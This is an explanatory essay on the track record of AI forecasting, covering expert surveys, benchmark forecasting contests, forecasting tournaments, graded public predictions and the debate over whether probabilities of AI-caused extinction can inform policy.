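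The well-known paper *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common predictions were 15 to 25 years ahead, and the paper reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts and past predictions that had already failed. If people always say "about twenty years", they would have said 1980 in 1960 and 2020 in 2000, so their dates depend more on when they made the prediction than on when AI will arrive.

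The comparison between experts and others turned out to rest on a mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The database had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison, since they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

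| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, although the percentages are rough because there are so few predictions. Predictions still cluster in every group except the last. One group's dates can differ from another's without being more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career in it, and early dates are more likely to be published. AI Impacts considers these the only substantial biases it knows of, and thinks predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but may still be fairly informative.

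Surveys reduce the selection bias in public predictions by also asking people who would never have announced a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, about three decades away. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for AI being able to do all tasks was 45 years ahead in 2016 and 18 years ahead in 2024. Researchers haven't just repeated a stock answer of twenty years, though this doesn't show whether their latest date is right.

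### How to report a median year

Adamczewski advises against giving only the median year. He pools the task and occupation answers from 2023 and suggests saying that experts think full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. If there is room, he would add that the middle half of experts put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. This tells readers that experts are unsure and that they disagree. But pooling also hides the effect of wording, one of the survey's most important findings, and produces a median of 2073 that neither question gave. Adamczewski replies that people who see two results choose the one they like. The articles he checked support him, but a reporter can make it harder to choose by putting both dates in one sentence: "Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2042, or every occupation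 by 2098."

A median year, reported with its question and survey date, can refute the claim that AI researchers all consider human-level AI centuries away, or that they all expect it within five years. Medians from repeated surveys can also show that opinion is shifting, if the questions stay the same. A median is a poor basis for a deadline, since the forecast with a median of 2047 also gave a 20% chance by 2031. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, wrote in the FAQ that the forecasts are rough estimates, and that they are often a better reason to study the subject urgently than to act on the exact numbers.

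## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The median date in an AI forecast can be too early or too late, and the range around it can be too narrow. Suppose a forecaster gives a median date of 2032 for some achievement, with an 80% range of 2026–2045, and it happens in 2027. Her median was five years too late, but her range contained the answer. People who say that experts "got AI wrong" usually mean that the median dates were off. A record of late medians doesn't by itself show that the experts were overconfident.

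### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began a contest to predict the best published scores on four of them at the end of June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for each date and competed for $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported these results for the first year:

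| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (short videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters' central guesses were too low on three benchmarks and too high on the fourth. The results for videos and altered images fell within the forecast ranges, though towards the edges. The results for MATH and MMLU fell in the far tails, where forecasters had put very little probability.

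The best system scored 6.9% on MATH in 2021, and forecasters predicted that the top score would be 12.7% when their forecasts fell due. On that day, a 50.3% score by a system called Minerva was published, roughly matching what the forecasters had predicted for 2025. Steinhardt, whose group created MATH, had been surprised that they expected so much even by then. The record before Minerva was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had ended a day earlier.

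So we shouldn't give much weight to a central guess for a single date, but a good range would have allowed for such a jump. One of Steinhardt's readers pointed out that scores on another benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The forecasters could have used new benchmarks as their reference class (the past cases a forecaster uses to get a starting frequency) and asked how often scores jump soon after publication.

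The platform was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, a participant who later co-wrote "AI 2027", complained about this limit. He thought there was a 40% chance that without it, the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, with no limit on width. They gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, but this happened in 2022.

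Forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast the best scores on MATH and MMLU as of June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, close to the middle. Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's range contained the MATH result but missed the MMLU result by a wide margin. Its median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing systems should already give 74.2%.

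Over the two years, three of the four MATH and MMLU results that Hypermind forecast were far above its forecast distributions. That is a bad record, though the misses share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than expected. Steinhardt's two successes are too few to show that he is calibrated. He published his reasons, so he could check those too. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data.

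### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months answering questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the institute, notes that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

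By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
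| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a one-in-32,000 chance of this combination, and the experts' figures a one-in-500 chance.

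The experts' ranges may also have been too narrow at the top. Steinhardt's central forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80.7%, close to the experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters, who had another year of information, gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed Steinhardt's 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. If a forecaster is calibrated, that chance should be about 5% on average. Steinhardt attributes his wider range to practice in calibration, since most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

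Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the settled questions. Experts expected more technical progress in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

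Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

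The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. A weak link could still exist, since 38 questions are too few to separate forecasters well. But neither side in the debate about AI risk can claim that the forecasters with the best short-term records agree with it.

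More of the tournament's AI questions will close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five of those experts answered. Participants also estimated when there would be an advanced AI that could, among other things, pass a two-hour test of imitating a human. The superforecasters' median was 2060 (90% range 2035–2120), and the median for all experts was 2046 (90% range 2029–2097). If such a system arrives before 2035, the date will fall outside the superforecasters' range.

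### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also run a monthly survey, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the questions concern 2027 or later, but some of those about earlier dates are already settled or nearly settled.

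In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

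In his October 2026 review of AI forecasts, Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The two figures may come from different models or different sets of problems, since the benchmark changes its problems over time. According to a reader of the institute's report, the hard section also had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so a score of 53% would mean eight. The best models before it had solved one each, and three between them. A few lucky solutions can therefore change the record score a lot, which is a reason for forecasters to give wide ranges. Still, both figures are more than twice the experts' median forecast for 2026.

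The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five, were also low. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Todd writes that most people expected three hours and that AI reached this in April. But METR's result had passed only the public's median, and experts and superforecasters could still be right if progress stopped.

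The panel's figures are close to an extrapolation of the older trend. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April becomes about 3.5 hours by the end of December. At the faster rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, it becomes about 5.5 hours. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine.

Revenue has grown faster than expected too. Todd reports that superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

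### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that nearly every group underestimated AI progress over the 18 months before his review. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts did somewhat better. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

He judges his own forecasts by the same standard. On FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual scores were 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. The results on both benchmarks fell outside his ranges. The results fell within his ranges for the other three forecasts, which covered the METR time horizon, the share of work tasks done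 with AI help, and revenue. His median for revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high.

Getting three out of five ranges right is weak evidence about Todd's calibration. If he meant his ranges to be right 80% of the time, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about one time in four, or about one time in twelve if he meant 90%. The count is also provisional, because the METR and revenue questions don't close until the end of the year.

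Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or return to the older trend, so he often guessed a value halfway between them. The midpoint is a reasonable central guess, but the forecast's range should cover both trends, since a narrow range around the midpoint may contain neither result. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may be as close to its next doubling as one that has doubled from 10% to 20%, even though the second gain is five times larger in percentage points.

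Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A reviewer with a different outlook might have started with employment and economic growth. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect AI to have little effect on either by now.

A survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest gives a more mixed picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares its median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

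| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
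| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were very close on two benchmarks, but predicted too little progress on two others and too much on one. They expected advanced AI unusually early, and half of them predicted that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed it would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold.

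The respondents' success on FrontierMath was partly due to timing. The survey was still open when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast of people who had answered before the announcement, so they had expected this progress at least a year too late. People who answered afterwards had the o3 result as a strong hint and gave much higher figures.

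People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on these questions than people who expected them later, though the difference could be chance. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy in forecasting the next year's benchmarks was little guide to who was right about the more distant future. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that people can agree on how fast scores will rise but disagree about how much the scores mean.

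### Solving a famous mathematical problem

The widest gap between forecast and apparent result is in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in about 2054. The question gave the Millennium Prize Problems as an example, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians have solved one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved another, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

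Todd thinks the model seems to have solved the Millennium problem but notes that nobody has formally validated the result and that validation could take several years. It is therefore too early to count the problem as solved. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model on other mathematical questions. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and the company warned that the rest could contain errors. The researchers' median forecast would look far too late even if only some of these other results on important open problems hold up.

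If the proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. This wouldn't show that the researchers' ranges were too narrow, because someone with a median of 2054 might have given a 1% or a 15% chance of success by 2026, and only someone who said 1% would have been badly surprised. Todd did give a probability for an early date, 7% by December 2027. He now calls that forecast "woefully off", and it would give him a Brier loss of 0.86.

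Other forecasters look better, partly because they answered different questions. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel considered whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem (*Wave 2*, 2025). Murphy and colleagues report a 60% chance of this by 2040. A correct proof in 2026 would count in the panel's favour even if AI had only given substantial help.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, but they gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030. If a journal accepts the proof in 2028, their median will have been seven years too late, but their distribution will still have allowed for that outcome.

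Other forecasts have expected progress too early. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes one that gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so the Brier loss was 0.36. If the September proof holds, that forecast was early by less than a year, while the median researcher's was decades too late.

### Ranges that cannot all be right

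We usually can't tell whether a range was too narrow until the outcome is known, but sometimes a group's answers show it in advance. Late in 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published a quiz with 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked readers to give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. One question was what percentage of the other participants the best available AI would beat in a well-known programming contest.

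Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, plotted readers' 90% confidence ranges for one question and found that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. At least half the readers will therefore be wrong whatever the answer is, even though those who had no idea could have given a range of 0% to 100%.

Suppose three readers forecast how good AI will be in 2027 and give the ranges 40–60%, 70–85% and 90–99%. Each range looks reasonable by itself, but none of them overlap, so at most one can be right. We can therefore say that the readers are too sure of themselves as a group before we know the result, though we need the result to say which of them was too optimistic or whether any of them was right.

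This is more direct evidence of overprecision about AI than the misses on MATH or FrontierMath. Those misses could come from one shared surprise, which even calibrated forecasters might occasionally experience. The limit in Carlini's data holds whatever the outcome, so bad luck can't explain it. He found similar overconfidence on all the questions, both among readers who expected AGI soon and those who thought language models would never be useful.

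His readers were volunteers on a personal website, and many may have spent only a few seconds on each answer. They also had to produce the ranges themselves, the format in which people do worst.

### Grading statements by prominent people

Well-known people rarely attach a range or a probability to their predictions about AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted four of them as misses. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold ones with early dates, so its results don't contradict Todd's finding that most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

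In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. By the ledger's criterion, this forecast would be correct if demand for radiologists or their number had fallen by about 2021. The number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, and there is a shortage.

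Hinton's statement contains advice and a prediction, and the number of radiologists is a fair test only of the advice, since following it would have made the shortage worse. The prediction was that software would read scans better than radiologists, which could come true while hospitals kept hiring, for example because they ordered more scans or needed doctors for other parts of the job. Testing it would require comparing the software of 2021 with radiologists on the same scans. "Completely obvious" implies a probability close to 100%, so if the software needed even six years, Hinton was overconfident about the date, though right about the direction.

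The ledger also lists a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a miss. He predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. If Amodei meant code at companies like his, he was too early but right that a large and rapid change was coming. He was presumably much further off if he meant all code, since few companies use AI as heavily as AI developers do.

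The choice of scoring method matters as much as the choice of what a forecast means. Suppose AI first writes 90% of Anthropic's code at the end of 2026. Someone who predicted the end of 2025 would be wrong by one year, and a sceptic who predicted 2035 would be wrong by nine. But suppose we instead score the probability each gave to it happening by the end of 2025. If the first person said 95% and the sceptic said 5%, their Brier losses would be 0.90 and 0.0025. These losses reflect the first person's severe overconfidence about the deadline, but not how badly the sceptic misjudged the pace of progress.

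Elon Musk's prediction for 2025, that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year", is harder to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* judges it mostly false but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. A system can beat almost everyone at contest mathematics and still fail at things most people find easy, and Musk didn't say which abilities counted. The ledger's title for the prediction, "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025", also leaves out "probably". If he meant a 70% chance, one miss is weak evidence about his calibration.

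The only forecast listed as correct in the ledger is Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The listing is based on a bet he made with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. But a bet shows only that someone thinks an event is more likely than the odds imply. A person who accepts odds of ten to one may still expect to lose, so winning the bet doesn't mean that Yudkowsky had called the result probable.

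A public forecaster can avoid most of these disputes with little extra effort. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes ten predictions for the year, two in each of five fields. In each field, the forecaster named one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. One of the easier tasks was to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as an ordinary ten-year-old. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. If AI managed nearly all ten, she probably underestimated its progress, and if it managed almost none, she probably overestimated it.

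## Probabilities of events that have no track record

We can check a set of 80% forecasts by counting how many come true, but we can't do this for forecasts of human extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 10% chance will look only slightly worse than one who gave it 1%, because both thought survival was very likely. Nobody will be left to compare their forecasts if humanity dies out. Many researchers and officials nevertheless state a probability that AI will wipe out humanity, often called their "p(doom)", and campaigners cite these numbers when they ask governments to restrict AI.

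### Why the numbers may deserve no authority

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished October 2026), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a probability needs justification. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. A forecaster could cite similar past events, a reliable theory, or her own record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can offer any of these for extinction by AI, so they consider the estimates guesses that people mistake for measurements.

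Insurers estimate the chance that a driver will crash by using accidents among similar drivers as a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to classify. No country had left the eurozone when Tetlock suggested treating a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

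The choice of reference class can change the answer enormously. Our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, so someone who counts centuries might start from a risk of extinction well below 0.1% for the next one. Someone who counts the other human species that lived at the same time as ours, such as the Neanderthals, will find that all of them died out. Both counts are correct, but we can't tell from them which is the better guide to our own risk.

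A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate when general AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and the method doesn't address whether people would lose control of AI.

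Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing suggests that a forecaster's skill on other questions extends to extinction by AI. Similarly, few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They add that a record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events of any kind, and support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster has the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

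Those totals are so large mainly because the two forecasters face different events, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A simpler check could in principle detect a forecaster who overstates rare risks. If she gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, she has probably been overstating them, since a calibrated forecaster would see this only about 5% of the time. But nobody can find 300 independent threats that resemble extinction by AI, so the objection still holds for forecasts of that kind.

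Without past cases, a theory or a relevant track record, forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

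Estimates of extinction risk may be too high, because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring may also push estimates up, since a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. This suggests that someone with a wide range of estimates should report a figure near the top of that range.

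The selection argument is plausible, but the scoring argument is weaker. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the average, about 0.5%, which may look inflated. But if half of all such threats carry a 1% risk and the other half almost none, about one in 200 will happen, and an insurer should base its premiums on a 0.5% risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the median might be closer to what people mean by a belief, but the average is still the better guide for someone who has to act before learning more. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution.

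### What they accept

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of extinction to justify laws that would restrict people's freedom, such as a ban on publishing AI models for anyone to download. They argue that a government owes the people such a law would restrict a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. They have no objection to these forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies, and they largely agree that one can in principle give a probability to a unique event. Nor do they oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

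They would rather see forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where a track record can show forecasters' skill. They warn that even these forecasts depend on how terms are defined. For example, they agreed with Metaculus forecasters, who at the time gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. But they thought this told policymakers very little, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

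The accuracy of a probability estimate matters more when the stakes are large. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk to 800,000. A government that took the first estimate literally could justify far more drastic measures than one that took the second literally, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can tell the two risks apart with any known method.

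### Doing without numbers

A government that refuses to state a probability still has to decide whether to act. For example, a restriction on AI might be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. A government that rejects it is acting as if the reduction would be smaller, even if no minister has named a figure.

One reader of the essay therefore asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the danger is negligible, and he replied that policies should also help if it is high. In the essay, they answer that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit freedom, which is also why they leave aside reasons forecasts might be too low. That political principle may be a good one, but it isn't evidence about how large the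 risk is.

Another reader objected to both sides that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk. That can't be worked out from a single estimate of 10%. We can estimate how likely an asteroid strike would be if nobody intervened. AI has no such baseline, because developers try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that works. An expert who says 10% may be assuming that governments will act, and if so, her estimate is a poor argument that they don't need to.

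Using words instead of numbers would not solve these problems, and words can hide disagreement. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their limit near 0.015%. If Khan had only said she was optimistic, they might have thought she agreed with them.

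The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. People are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy by then, but only the second would require breaking the known laws of physics.

Alexander also denies that giving a probability implies any particular amount of knowledge. A 50% chance can be based on a great deal of evidence or on none. It describes only how likely the outcomes are, and a listener who wants to know more can ask. He compares this to answering "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism and again when asked whether monkey blood does. Many careful studies support the answer about vaccines, while the answer about monkey blood rests only on the lack of any reason to think it causes autism.

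This is a good account of what probabilities mean, but Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how people interpret them, and few listeners will ask what "10%" is based on.

Alexander adds that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Almost everyone finds that figure absurd, which he takes as a reason to think that we do know something. We know, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. But the starting figure depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we distinguish extinction, a golden age and neither, complete ignorance seems to give extinction a probability of one third instead of one half. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't determine a number, and forecasters who add the same evidence to different starting points can reach very different probabilities.

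### How far the tournament record carries over

Alexander's best evidence for giving probabilities to events with no track record is that some people do it well. If the forecasting group Samotsvety gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, a trader who relies on the group's figures will do better over many such questions than one who picks numbers at random. Mellers and colleagues provide a larger test, a tournament whose questions concerned events that many scholars would call unique, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria by the end of 2016. Of almost a million combined forecasts, about 86% were on the right side of 50%.

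However, the tournament's events were less unusual than they sound. Assad had never been overthrown, but many other rulers had. The deadlines were short, and because the sponsor tried to leave out very unlikely events, we can't learn much from the results about who can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

Skill in forecasting AI's abilities would only partly help in estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Suppose two forecasters each split that risk for this century into the chance that someone builds superintelligence and the chance that it then kills everyone. One estimates 80% and 0.1%, for a total risk of 0.08%. The other estimates 40% and 50%, for a total of 20%. Their records on AI milestones might show who better estimates the chance that superintelligence is built, but adopting that estimate would change the other forecaster's total by only a factor of two. Their estimates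 of the chance that it would then kill everyone differ by a factor of 500, and no track record tests those directly. This is consistent with the 2022 tournament, where participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

### Keynes and Knight on incalculable uncertainty

Economists argued about such cases a century ago. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, John Maynard Keynes denied in his *Treatise on Probability*, published the same year, that practical judgement can give every probability a numerical value.

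Keynes (1937) later argued in *The General Theory of Employment* that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, or the position of wealthy people in the society of 1970. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He called such matters uncertain, whereas roulette was not and even the weather was only moderately so. He added that people have to act anyway, and therefore behave as if they had multiplied every good and bad outcome by its probability. He complained that the economics of his day used this pretence to hide how little anyone knew.

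Both sides of the AI dispute could quote this passage. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that some numbers have no basis, but also the point that decision-makers can't avoid acting as if they had a basis for them. And people can estimate more now than they could in 1937. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. One success proves little, but the tournaments included many questions about conflict. Good forecasters now seem able to estimate the chance of a war in the next few months, though perhaps still not the price of copper in twenty years.

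### Should thin evidence lead to an interval?

Some philosophers think that a person with poor evidence should have an interval of probabilities instead of a single one. Elga (2010) illustrates this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, although he rejects it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It seems arbitrary to say that the chance of the next object being toothpaste is 54% rather than 18% or 91%, and thinking faster wouldn't help. An interval such as "10% to 80%" seems more natural.

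The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a state of mind as a committee. Each member has an exact probability and updates it on new evidence in the usual way, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If their probabilities range from 10% to 80%, she believes that the chance is at least 10% but has no view on whether it is more than 50%. With a single probability, she would give 50% both to a coin she knows is fair and to one she knows nothing about. The committee lets her distinguish the two, because its members all give 50% for the fair coin but disagree about the other.

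Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem suggests that many people do think this way. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the chance of red. They would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that the chance of blue or yellow is two thirds. No single set of probabilities fits both choices if people want to maximise their expected winnings. The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow counts equally on both sides. If blue is instead given an interval of 0 to two thirds, the choices make sense as a dislike of unknown odds. Others explain them as ordinary suspicion that the person offering the bet may know something about the urn.

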